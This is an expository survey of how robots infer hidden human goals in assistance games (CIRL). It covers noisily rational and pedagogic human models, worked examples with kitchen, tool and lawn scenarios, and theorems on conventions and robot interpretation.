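# How noisy or suboptimal human choices affect a robot's inference of human goals in shared tasks

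## The shared task, the hidden reward and the models of the human

Reward inference is the problem of working out what a person wants from what they do. A robot faces it whenever it has to help with a task whose goal nobody has spelled out, which is common because people are bad at writing down their goals in full. People's actions are imperfect evidence of what they want, because they make mistakes, follow habits, plan only a few steps ahead, and sometimes act partly for show because they know the robot is watching. To infer a goal from such behaviour, the robot has to assume something about how people choose. If that assumption is wrong, the robot may help with the wrong thing or fail to help when it could have.

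*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a person and a robot preparing a meal from bread, meat and tomatoes. The person wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomatoes), but cannot tell the robot which. At every step, each of them prepares one unit of an ingredient or nothing. Both earn 1 if they make the right meal and 0 otherwise. The robot therefore has to infer the meal from what she prepares, and it has to start helping before the answer is obvious, because by then she will have done most of the cooking.

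### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave this situation its usual mathematical form. They named it after the title of their paper, CIRL for short; many later papers say "assistance game". Its parts are:

- a set of states S (in the kitchen, how much of each ingredient is ready);
- two sets of actions, one for the human and one for the robot;
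- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state once both have acted;
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players share and which depends on a hidden parameter θ (the recipe);
- a prior, the probability of each starting state and each θ before anyone moves;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The person sees θ and the robot does not, though both know the prior over θ. A solution is a pair of policies (rules for choosing actions), one for the person and one for the robot, that maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards. The robot receives the reward that the true θ assigns, even while it does not know θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without a separate reward for either.

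The details vary from paper to paper. In the kitchen both players move at once, whereas *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) has the human move first and the robot respond. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) allows θ to change from one round to the next. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trains an assistant to help build houses in Minecraft, where θ is the finished house and has more than 10^400 possible values, compared with fewer than twenty in earlier work.

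Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the older and simpler idea. It infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour under a given reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell developed early methods and found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a problem that remains. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, fits any behaviour. Malik and colleagues point out that IRL usually rests on two unstated assumptions: the robot only watches, and the person acts as an expert who ignores the robot's need to learn.

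Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that the person acts as though alone and that the robot adopts the person's reward as its own. Neither assumption suits a shared task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a person making coffee in front of a robot. If the person does it efficiently, the robot never sees where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the heat too long. And a robot that learns that people want coffee in the morning should not start trying to get coffee for itself. In the assistance game, the robot aims from the start to maximize the person's reward, but has to learn what that reward is. IRL still has a place in the game as the robot's best response to a person who demonstrates as though alone, although demonstrating that way is not in general the best way to teach.

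### Belief, Bayes' rule and the human model

The robot keeps track of its uncertainty as a belief b, which assigns a probability to each possible θ. When the person takes action a in state s, the robot updates by Bayes' rule:

new b(θ) ∝ P(a | s, θ) × old b(θ)

The robot multiplies its previous probability for each θ by the chance that a person with that θ would have taken the observed action, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and this belief, so the robot doesn't need to store the rest of the history.

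The factor P(a | s, θ) is the likelihood. It is also the human model, the robot's assumption about how likely each action is under each possible reward. Bayes' rule does not supply this assumption, so someone has to specify it.

Suppose the two recipes in the kitchen are equally likely at first, and the robot assumes the person starts with a random kind of ingredient from her recipe. A sandwich-maker would then start with bread half the time, and a soup-maker a third of the time. If she reaches for bread, the robot's belief that she is making a sandwich rises from 50% to 60%. If the robot instead assumes that soup-makers always start with tomatoes, the same action makes it certain that she is making a sandwich. What the robot can infer from an action depends on what she would have done if she had wanted something else, which is why Lazarski and Fernández Fisac stress that the belief update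 depends on the entire human policy as well as on the observed action.

Two lines of work brought this approach into use. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) replaced a single best-fitting reward with a probability distribution over rewards, and included a number for the robot's confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well. In cognitive science, *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) used nearly the same mathematics to describe how people infer each other's goals. Participants watched animated figures move through simple mazes and judged what the figures' goals were. A model that inferred goals from the figures' movements, using a noisy model of planning, predicted these judgements well.

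### Models of the human

The simplest model is the expected-value human, who always picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Researchers write this expected reward as Q(s, a; θ), the value of taking action a in state s when the goal is θ. Its value also depends on what the person expects the robot to do, and two assumptions about this are common.

An expected-value human who ignores the robot computes Q as if she were working alone. Classical IRL assumes this kind of human; Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the assumption "demonstration by expert", and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the person "solipsistic". One who accounts for the robot's response computes Q for the pair, including what the robot will do after seeing her move. For example, a soup-maker who needs bread, meat and tomatoes will find them equally good first moves if she ignores the robot, but will prefer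 tomatoes if she accounts for its response, because the robot will infer her goal sooner.

The literature uses "rational" both for a human who anticipates the robot and for one who ignores it. The rational human of Malik and colleagues takes the robot's plan into account, while the "principle of rationality" in Baker and colleagues concerns a figure alone in a maze. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use the same rationality parameter for both kinds of human. A claim that a method works "for rational humans" therefore means little unless we know which values the human is assumed to maximise.

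The noisily rational human, also called Boltzmann-rational, makes mistakes, and makes cheap mistakes more often than costly ones. The probability that she picks action a is

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ))

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to her. The rationality parameter β sets how reliable she is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β goes to infinity she stops making errors. (Choices alone cannot separate β from the scale of the rewards, so a value of β means something only once the units of reward are fixed.) The formula takes either version of Q, with the robot ignored or counted in.

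The Boltzmann model comes from the psychology of choice. In 1959 Duncan Luce proposed that the odds between two options should not depend on what other options are available. As *LESS is More* (2020) recounts, this axiom implies that each option has some desirability and that people choose it with probability proportional to that desirability. If desirability is an exponential function of reward, the result is the Boltzmann formula. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, explains why the exponential is less arbitrary than it looks. Suppose the odds of choosing a over b are an increasing function ψ of the difference in their values, d₁. Add a third option c, and let d₂ be the difference in value between b and c. The odds of a over b times the odds of b over c must equal the odds of a over c, so ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). The only increasing functions with that property are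 exponentials. The argument needs at least three options, because many other increasing functions would work with only two.

Robotics researchers adopted the same form but derived it differently. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) derives it from the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most spread-out distribution that matches the recorded behaviour. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives it by assuming a person who settles for "good enough". The further she is willing to fall short of the best reward on average, the lower her β.

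None of these derivations is evidence that people choose this way, and one consequence of Luce's axiom is odd. If a drawer holds one right tool worth 1 and ten identical wrong ones worth 0, the formula at β = 1 predicts that she picks the right tool only 21% of the time, because the wrong one comes in ten copies. This matters in robotics, where a person can carry out a movement in countless nearly identical ways. *LESS is More* therefore proposes a replacement for the formula, while Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid the problem by treating equivalent actions as one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also argues for considering alternatives, such as models in which people add random noise to each option's value and then choose the highest.

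The errors described so far are random. A systematic bias shifts choices away from the best option in the same direction every time. For example, a short-sighted person undervalues distant rewards in every decision, and a person with a habit keeps choosing the familiar option. The idea comes from the study of human judgement. Malik and colleagues call perfect rationality unrealistic, citing Herbert Simon's work from the 1950s and that of Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman from the 1970s. The noisily rational model does not represent systematic biases. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) observes that the standard approach to learning rewards from human feedback treats β as a single fixed number for how noisy the feedback is overall.

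The pedagogic human chooses actions partly for what they tell the robot. The idea draws on earlier research into teaching and communication: Dragan and Srinivasa, for instance, studied in 2013 how to find the motion that best conveys an intention. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus doing*, then found in experiments that people who are teaching a task by demonstration act differently from people who are simply doing it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, supply the vocabulary for both sides of the exchange:

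- The literal human acts for the task itself and ignores what the robot will learn.
- The literal robot interprets her actions on the assumption that she is literal.
- The pedagogic human chooses actions that will inform a literal robot.
- The pragmatic robot interprets actions on the assumption that the human is pedagogic. (Milli and Dragan themselves mostly call it the pedagogic robot.)

In the kitchen example, a literal robot becomes 60% sure of the sandwich when it sees bread. A pragmatic robot becomes certain, because it reasons that a human who was making soup and wanted to be understood would have started with tomatoes. One could go on to model a human who anticipates the pragmatic robot, and so on, but most of the research stops at the pragmatic robot.

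Papers differ on why the pedagogic human teaches. In Milli and Dragan's simulations, she gets the task reward plus a bonus whenever the robot's belief in the true reward rises. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, she cares about the robot's belief only because it changes what the robot does next. She is therefore a noisy version of the expected-value human who accounts for the robot's response, and she has no reason to teach a robot that cannot use the information.

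### A worked example: two tools

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a smaller task than the kitchen. A person has one of two jobs in mind, and each calls for a different tool, A or B. The right tool is worth 1 to her and the wrong one is worth 0. The robot initially assigns each job a probability of 1/2. She is literal and noisily rational with a true β of 1, so she picks the right tool with probability e/(e + 1), or 73.1%.

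She picks job A. A robot that assumes β = 1 now assigns a 73.1% probability to her wanting job A, which is the correct probability. A robot that assumes β = 5 sees the same choice and assigns 99.3%.

The robot's confidence matters when it has to decide whether to act. Suppose it gains 1 for acting on the right goal, loses 3 for acting on the wrong one, and gets 0 for waiting. Acting then has a positive expected reward only if the robot is more than 75% sure of the goal. The robot that assumes β = 1 is 73.1% sure, so it waits. The robot that assumes β = 5 acts and expects a reward of about 0.97. But the human picks the wrong tool 26.9% of the time, so this robot's average reward is 0.731 − 3 × 0.269, or about −0.08, which is worse than the 0 it would get by waiting.

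The well-calibrated robot can do better than that if waiting carries no penalty. It can watch two choices and act only if they match. The human picks the right tool twice with probability 53.4% and the wrong tool twice with probability 7.2%. Otherwise her two picks differ, the robot's belief returns to even, and it waits. Its average reward is 0.534 − 3 × 0.072, or about +0.32. If it keeps watching until one tool is two picks ahead, which takes 3.3 picks on average, its average reward is about +0.52.

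Each pick in this example shifts the robot's log odds by β towards the tool she picked. A robot that assumes too high a β therefore acts on too little evidence. Assuming too low a β does less harm. A robot that assumes β = 0.5 waits for a lead of three picks instead of two, so it acts later but is right more often when it does.

The most overconfident robot assumes that the human never makes errors. Jeon and colleagues note that as β goes to infinity, each choice becomes a hard constraint, and the robot discards every reward function under which the choice was not the best available. Suppose she wants job A but her hand slips and she picks B. The robot gives that pick probability zero under job A, so its belief in job A drops to zero. No later evidence can raise it, because Bayes' rule updates a belief by multiplying it. If she then picks A, that pick has probability zero under job B, so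 the update requires dividing zero by zero. If the robot instead assumes β = 5, its belief in job A falls to 0.7% after the slip, returns to 50% after one correct pick and reaches 99.3% after two. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves more generally that after a mistaken choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

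More observations help the robot overcome random error in a person's choices, but not bias. Suppose tool A is by her hand and tool B is on a far shelf, and out of habit she picks A 73.1% of the time whichever job she has in mind. She wants job B. After ten picks, the robot has typically seen about seven As and three Bs. With β = 1, it then assigns 98.2% probability to job A, and ten more picks will probably raise that further. If her errors had been random, the typical split would have been seven Bs and three As, and the robot would have assigned 98.2% probability to job B. No choice of β corrects the error caused by her habit, because any positive value shifts the belief towards job A and zero leaves it unchanged. The robot needs a model that includes the habit, and under that model her picks carry no information about the job.

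### How researchers measure the damage

Studies in this area measure success in different ways. One measure is how accurately the reward the robot infers matches what the person wants. Milli and Dragan use the probability that the robot's top guess is the true reward function, while Ramachandran and Amir use the distance between the estimated and true rewards. Another measure is task success, which in the kitchen means whether the right meal gets made. Laidlaw and colleagues measure how much of the goal house the pair completes, how many building actions the human has to take, and how much of the house the assistant builds.

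Regret is the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the true reward function from the start. In the tool example, such a robot earns 1. The robot that waits after one pick has a regret of 1, the overconfident one 1.08, and the one that acts on two matching picks 0.68.

These measures can disagree. After one pick, the robots that assume β = 1 and β = 5 have the same top guess and so the same accuracy, 73.1%, but one of them loses reward by acting on that guess. In simulations in 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues scored the same runs by regret, by the distance between the inferred and true rewards, and by the difference between the behaviours those rewards imply. They found relatively little correlation among the three.

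Papers define "regret" differently. The "assistance regret" of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compares the pair's reward with that of the best joint policies in hindsight, or with a fixed fraction of it. In those policies, the robot still sees only the human's actions. If a person has ten possible goals but only two buttons to press, a robot that relies on the buttons can't match one that already knows the goal. Unlike ordinary regret, assistance regret doesn't count that shortfall against the pair.

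## Theory: what the best human and robot pair would do

The shared reward in an assistance game gives the human a reason to teach the robot. If a small sacrifice now leads to a much better response from the robot, a human who maximizes expected value and anticipates that response will make the sacrifice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this with a game small enough to solve by hand.

### The office-supplies game

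A person wants paperclips and staples. Her reward for p paperclips and q staples is θp + (1 − θ)q, where θ lies between 0 and 1. At θ = 1 she cares only about paperclips, and at θ = 0 only about staples. The robot does not know θ and initially treats every value as equally likely. The person acts once, making two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches her and then acts once, making 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

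An expert who ignores the robot earns 2(1 − θ) from two staples, 2θ from two paperclips, and 1 from one of each, whatever the value of θ. One of each is therefore never strictly the best choice, and she picks it only at θ = 0.5, where all three options tie.

Now suppose the robot knows that she behaves this way. If she makes two staples, it concludes that θ is below 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot with nothing more to learn should act on the average θ in its belief, which here is 0.25. At that value, 90 staples are worth 67.5, while 50 staples and 50 paperclips are worth 50 in total, so the robot makes 90 staples. By the same reasoning, if she makes two paperclips, it makes 90 paperclips. If she makes one of each, the robot knows that θ = 0.5. Fifty of each are then worth 50 in total, while 90 of either kind are worth 45, so it makes 50 of each.

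A human who counts in these responses is really choosing between 92 staples, 51 of each and 92 paperclips. They are worth 92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ. She stops preferring staples to the mixture at the point where

92(1 − θ) = 51, which gives θ = 41/92, or about 0.446.

By symmetry she starts to prefer paperclips at θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. Between those two values she makes one of each, whereas the expert did so only at exactly 0.5. The rewards at θ = 0.49 show why:

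| She makes | Her items earn | The robot's items earn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| two staples | 1.02 | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| one of each | 1.00 | 50.0 | 51.00 |
| two paperclips | 0.98 | 44.1 | 45.08 |

She loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. The robot has no reason to change its responses to this new human. When it sees one of each, the average θ in its belief is still 0.5, and when it sees two staples, the average falls to 0.22, which makes 90 staples an even better choice. Each player's policy is now the best response to the other's, so the pair is in equilibrium.

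This example proves a theorem about apprenticeship games, in which the human demonstrates during a learning phase and the robot later acts alone. In some of these games, if the robot responds optimally to an expert demonstrator, the human's best response is to stop demonstrating as an expert. The example does not show how much teaching helps in general. In the office-supplies game, it helps little on average because most values of θ give the person a clear favourite. Averaged over all θ, the expert and her robot earn 69. Teaching adds 0.27, and a robot that knew θ from the start would add 0.28.

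Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also concluded that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach quickly, and therefore to violate the robot's built-in assumption of expert behaviour.

### One planner for two players

Larger games need a general method, but general algorithms for planning with two players who know different things take doubly exponential time. Assistance games are easier because the players' knowledge differs only in θ, which the human learns at the start.

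Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to turn the game into a planning problem for a single agent. This agent is an imaginary coordinator who sees what both players see but does not know θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a decision rule, such as "prepare bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". The human applies the rule to her own θ. The coordinator sees the resulting action and updates its belief about θ, which is the same as the robot's. For every pair of policies in the original game, some coordinator policy earns the same reward.

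The coordinator's task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of one agent planning when it cannot see the whole state. Here the hidden part is θ. The number of hidden states is manageable, since it is only the number of world states times the number of possible θs. The trouble lies in the number of actions. A decision rule has to name a human action for every possible θ, so the coordinator chooses among

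|A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R|

combinations, where |A_H| and |A_R| are the numbers of human and robot actions and |Θ| is the number of possible reward functions. In the kitchen each player has four actions (three ingredients or nothing). Two recipes give 64 combinations and six recipes give 16,384.

Exact POMDP algorithms take time exponential in the number of actions, so they quickly become impractical as problems grow. When Malik and colleagues tried one on a kitchen task with only two ingredients, it took 4.4 seconds with two recipes and 395 seconds with three, and it ran out of memory with four.

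### The modified Bellman update

Malik and colleagues removed the exponential term by changing one step of the calculation. Planning algorithms of this kind start at the end of the task and work backwards. At each stage, a Bellman update computes the value of acting now from the already computed values of what can happen next.

The objects it evaluates are conditional plans for the robot. An example is "prepare meat now; then, if she prepared bread, prepare bread; if she prepared tomatoes, prepare tomatoes; if she prepared meat, do nothing". The modified update treats each plan σ as follows:

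1. Take the robot's action now, a_R, and the follow-up plan v(a_H) that it will adopt after each human action a_H. The value α of each follow-up plan is known for every state and every θ.
2. For each θ, work out how well each human action would turn out, given that the robot follows this plan: Q_H(s, a_H, σ; θ) = Σ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) × α_v(a_H)(s′; θ), where the sum runs over possible next states s′ and T gives their probabilities.
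3. For each θ, keep the human action with the highest Q_H and discard the others.
4. Set the value of the plan to α_σ(s; θ) = R(s; θ) + γ max Q_H(s, a_H, σ; θ), with the maximum taken over her actions.

When the calculation gets back to the start of the task, the robot picks the plan with the highest value averaged over its belief about θ.

Step 3 prunes every decision rule except the human's best response to the robot's plan. This works because the human knows θ, so once the robot's plan is fixed, her best action when making soup doesn't depend on what she would have done if she were making a sandwich. The algorithm can therefore solve for each recipe separately instead of trying every combination of instructions across recipes.

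Malik and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is still optimal and that the time and memory needed for each step fall by a factor of |A_H|^|Θ|. In the two-ingredient kitchen, their method took 0.11 seconds with three recipes, about 3,500 times faster than the standard method, and 0.31 seconds with six. With three ingredients, their method took five seconds, while the standard method failed to finish within the two-hour limit.

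The same change lets in humans who make mistakes. Step 4 assumes that she always takes the best action. Malik and colleagues replace the maximum with an average over what she might do:

α_σ(s; θ) = R(s; θ) + γ Σ π_H(a_H | Q_H) × Q_H(s, a_H, σ; θ)

Here π_H is the probability that she picks each action, given the values of all of them. The Boltzmann formula with some β is one possible π_H, and the calculation takes no more computation than before. However, the proof of optimality relies on the maximum, so it covers only a human who makes no errors.

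The method's main limitation is that the designer must know π_H and supply it. If the designer enters β = 5 for a person whose β is 1, the algorithm computes a plan suited to someone with β = 5, and nothing in the calculation reveals the mistake. The method also requires π_H to depend on the action values, which rules out a person who reaches for the nearest tool out of habit, whatever job she has in mind.

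### Waiting as a signal

Malik and colleagues used a faster algorithm to examine what the best pair does in the kitchen with two recipes. The robot starts by preparing meat, and the human moves at the same time.

A literal human picks at random among the ingredients that suit her recipe, so the robot is often unsure which meal she wants, and the pair sometimes makes the wrong one. In the jointly optimal solution, a soup-maker always prepares tomatoes, while a sandwich-maker does nothing. When the robot sees her wait, it infers that a soup-maker would have prepared tomatoes and starts on the sandwich.

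A person cooking alone would never gain by waiting, but here waiting does not slow the pair down. Soup needs four units of ingredients, so two cooks need both of their first two turns. A sandwich needs three, which leaves one spare turn that she can use to signal her goal by waiting.

Malik and colleagues say the human waits because any ingredient might confuse the robot. This is true if the robot treats bread as a possible first choice for soup-makers. But if soup-makers reliably start with tomatoes, bread identifies the sandwich just as well as waiting does, and the meal is ready on the same turn. Waiting is one of several workable conventions, and it works only if the robot uses the same one.

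### A noisily rational teacher

A year earlier, in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) had worked out an equilibrium for a human who teaches the robot but also makes mistakes. They took the idea from a 2014 model of human teaching by Patrick Shafto, Noah Goodman and Thomas Griffiths, in which a teacher picks examples, somewhat noisily, to lead the learner to the right belief. In the 2017 version, the human cares about the team's reward and teaches only to the extent that a better-informed robot would increase it.

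She chooses by the Boltzmann formula, but the value of an action now also depends on the robot's belief b:

P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

(The robot's action a_R appears because they assume that the human can see what the robot is starting to do before she commits to an action.) The robot uses these same probabilities in Bayes' rule to update its belief, then takes the action with the highest expected value.

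The definition is circular because the value of her action depends on how the robot will interpret it, the interpretation depends on how likely she is to take that action under each goal, and those likelihoods depend on the values of her actions. An equilibrium is a set of values and interpretations that are consistent with each other. Fisac and colleagues find one at each step, working backwards from the end of the task as before. They assume that the human can work out what the robot currently believes, and they count her misjudgements of it as part of the noise.

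In one of their examples, a person wants soup, which contains no spinach, but the robot initially believes she wants salad, which does. On her second turn she waits. A pragmatic robot reasons that she would have added spinach if she wanted salad, so it switches to soup. A literal robot does not switch. The human behaves identically with both robots, so the whole improvement in this case comes from the robot's interpretation. The meaning of waiting depends on what the person would have done if she had wanted the other dish, so here it means soup, whereas in the kitchen of Malik and colleagues it meant a sandwich.

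### Arriving at the same convention

There can be more than one equilibrium of this kind. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. When she wants the red object, she should press red if the robot takes red to mean red, and blue if it takes red to mean blue, so both conventions are consistent.

Suppose that the right object is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, that the human is equally likely to want either, and that β = 2. Under either convention, she presses the correct button 88% of the time, and the robot is right to trust her choice. In a third equilibrium, the robot ignores the buttons and always fetches the red object. She then has no reason to prefer either button and presses at random, so her presses carry no information and the robot is right to ignore them. It brings the right object half the time. The pair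 does worst when the two players follow different conventions, because the robot then brings the right object only 12% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' optimal pair is the best that the human and robot can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ. A designer can program only the robot's half of that plan. They acknowledged this gap and left how two independent players reach matching policies to later work. Fisac and colleagues suggested that people settle on whichever convention stands out, such as red for red. Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points.

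Lazarski and Fernández Fisac turned this suggestion into a procedure. Their focal point is the literal human, who ignores the robot. They compute how a literal robot would respond to her, then the best human reply to that robot, and finally the best robot reply to that human.

In one example, two blocks are already stacked, and the person and then the robot each add one more. The target is either an L, which needs one new block on top and one at the side, or a shape that needs both at the side. A person building an L alone could place either block first, so a first block at the side fits both shapes. A person who anticipates how the robot will interpret her move puts her block on top if she wants the L and at the side if she wants the other shape. Neither choice makes the shape harder to complete, because the robot can add the missing block.

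They proved that one round of this reasoning reaches an optimal equilibrium under two conditions. Each goal must have best signals that no other goal shares, and signalling must not reduce the reward below what a fully informed pair would get. These conditions are demanding. The first requires the human to have at least as many distinct actions as there are goals, and the office-supplies game fails the second because signalling at θ = 0.49 lowers the reward by 0.02. The proof also applies only in the limit where neither player makes errors, and it requires both to start with the same idea of how a person would act alone.

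Another way to avoid the problem is to hold the human model fixed and compute only the assistant's best response to it, as Laidlaw and colleagues did in their Minecraft game. The human then becomes part of the environment, which leaves an ordinary POMDP that they solved approximately with neural networks and tree search. Their human model chooses actions from the state and the goal alone, so it does not adapt its actions to how the assistant will interpret them. The assistant can still learn whatever those actions reveal under its human model, but the two no longer develop a code together.

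### Learning a convention by playing

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied whether the two players could learn matching conventions from experience. Their game lasts T rounds. An outside player, called nature, fixes every round's goal before play starts. In each round the human sees the goal and acts, the assistant sees only her action and responds, and both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. The assistant learns only the reward for its own response. The human knows the goal, so she can work out what any pair of actions would have earned.

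Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by assistance regret, which compares performance with that of the best fixed pair of rules in hindsight. Finding that pair is hard even for a planner who controls both players. Suppose the human has k actions, which serve only as signals. The assistant can then use at most k different responses, each of which satisfies some of the goals. Choosing k responses that together satisfy as many goals as possible is the maximum coverage problem, and Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than a fraction 1 − 1/e of the optimum, about 63%, is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues showed that no efficient learning algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction with regret that grows reasonably slowly, unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem efficiently (RP = NP), which most computer scientists doubt. This is a worst-case result,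 and particular games may be much easier.

They then proved that two separate learners can reach that 63%. The human simulates a planner that controls both players, gives it the goals seen so far, and plays the human half of its plan. The assistant, which doesn't receive the other half, keeps a separate record for each human action, learns from its rewards which response works, and drops responses that no longer work.

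The pair's shortfall is at most the planner's own regret, plus the assistant's loss from adapting to the planner's changes of convention, plus a small term for chance. The human should therefore change her convention rarely, and the assistant should adapt quickly when she does. The proposed planner changes convention about √T times in T rounds. The assistant loses about √(pT) in adapting to p changes, so the total shortfall grows roughly as T^(3/4) and the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

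If the players can agree on a code beforehand, the shortfall grows only as about √T, which is the best possible rate. The code is a random string of actions that signals a change, followed by actions that specify the assistant's new rule. With ten possible human actions, ten possible responses and a million rounds, the signal takes 12 rounds and the rule another 10. The chance that the string ever appears by accident is at most one in a million. It is not known whether the players could achieve the same rate without an agreed code.

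These guarantees fail if nature can choose each goal after seeing how the pair has played so far. With three goals and two signals, nature can always find a goal that the pair will communicate correctly at most half the time, because the two players randomize separately. The best fixed pair of rules would succeed in at least two-thirds of the rounds, so the learners score at least a sixth of a point per round less than those rules would, however long they play.

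The proofs also assume that the human carries out her half of the algorithm exactly. They show that separate players can learn to coordinate without agreeing on anything in advance, but they do not cover a person who makes errors or changes her signals for reasons of her own.

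## Theory: whether a robot should assume it is being taught

In theory, a human and a robot do best when the human teaches and the robot expects her to, but in practice the robot cannot be sure that she is teaching. In Milli and Dragan's example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and must work out from one demonstration whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is open, both routes suit the person equally well, so a literal person takes either with equal probability, while a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to show that it is open. If the grass is off limits, both kinds of person keep to the pavement.

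Suppose the robot starts out 50% sure that the grass is open and then sees her take the pavement. A literal robot lowers its estimate to 33%. A pragmatic robot lowers it to zero, because a teacher would have crossed the grass if she could. Either robot may be wrong about whether she is teaching. If she is literal, she may have chosen the pavement at random, and the pragmatic robot is too sure that the grass is closed. If she is teaching, the literal robot stays unsure even though her choice shows that the grass is closed. Milli and Dragan asked which mistake is worse.

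### The ranking theorem

Let U(human, robot) be the average payoff of a pair, which can be either the reward it earns or the accuracy of the robot's inference. Milli and Dragan proved that in any game where both players share the payoff,

U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic).

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. The pragmatic robot is the best response to the pedagogic human, so the literal robot cannot do better with her.
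2. The pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does, by definition.
3. The literal robot is the best response to the literal human, so the pragmatic robot cannot do better with her.

The mismatched pairs rank second and last, so a literal robot with a teacher never does worse than a pragmatic robot with someone who isn't teaching.

The theorem requires little of the human, who can make any kind of error as long as her attempt to teach leaves the pair no worse off with a literal robot than if she had not tried. A person who badly misjudges what the robot will learn from her could fail to meet this condition. The requirement on the robot is stricter, because it has to respond optimally to the exact policy of the human it assumes, including her errors.

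*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) tested a learner that does not meet this requirement. In simulation, one robot arm showed another how to arrange blocks to reach one of 35 possible goals. The learner had no model of the teacher. It inferred the goal by working out which one would have made it move the same way itself. The "pragmatic" version, unlike the literal one, also earned a reward in training whenever it recognised its own goal from its own movements. After 100 demonstrations per goal from a teacher who made no effort to be clear, the pragmatic learner identified 61.3% of goals and the literal one 30.9%, the reverse of the theorem's last inequality. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the literal learner was not a best response to that teacher. With 1,000 demonstrations per goal,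 the two scored nearly the same, at 76.0% and 75.3%.

### The worst case and the average

The ranking favours the literal robot if the designer wants to protect against the worst case. Each robot does worst with a literal human, and with her the literal robot does at least as well as the pragmatic one. Milli and Dragan conclude that literal interpretation is more robust. They also suggest that making robots easier to teach might be better than making them more pragmatic. The second inequality partly supports this, since a person who learns how a literal robot interprets her can increase the pair's reward.

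A designer who cares about the average needs to know more. The two mismatched pairs differ in both the human and the robot, and the designer chooses only the robot. Suppose the person is pedagogic with probability p. The pragmatic robot then does better on average if

p × [U(pedagogic, pragmatic) − U(pedagogic, literal)] > (1 − p) × [U(literal, literal) − U(literal, pragmatic)].

The first bracket, G, is the gain from recognising a teacher, and the second, L, is the loss from assuming there is a teacher when there isn't. The condition becomes p > L / (G + L). The theorem guarantees that neither G nor L is negative, but it does not determine which is larger.

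The lawn shows how much this can vary. Suppose the robot gains 1 if it crosses open grass, loses c if it crosses forbidden grass, and earns 0 on the pavement. After seeing the person take the pavement, the literal robot is still 33% sure that the grass is open, so it crosses if c is below 1/2. It therefore crosses whatever she does, and earns (1 − c)/2 on average with either kind of person. The pragmatic robot crosses only if she did. It earns 1/2 on average with a teacher but only 1/4 with a literal person, who uses open grass half the time. This gives

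G = c/2, L = 1/4 − c/2, and a break-even p of 1 − 2c.

If the penalty for a trespass is 0.1, the pragmatic robot is the better choice only when more than 80% of people are teachers, but 20% is enough if the penalty is 0.4. The ranking is the same in both cases.

Instead of committing to either assumption, the robot can average the two human models, weighted by p and 1 − p, and use the result in Bayes' rule. If p is correct, this robot does at least as well on average as the other two, because it is the best response to the actual mix of people. In the lawn example, it crosses after seeing her take the pavement whenever p is below 1 − 2c.

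If p is wrong, the robot can still correct it by watching the same person for longer. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that sorts ten screws into short and long without knowing the cut-off length. Before each sort, a person points to one short screw. Some people tend to choose the short screw nearest the cut-off, which nearly reveals the cut-off, and others choose one at random.

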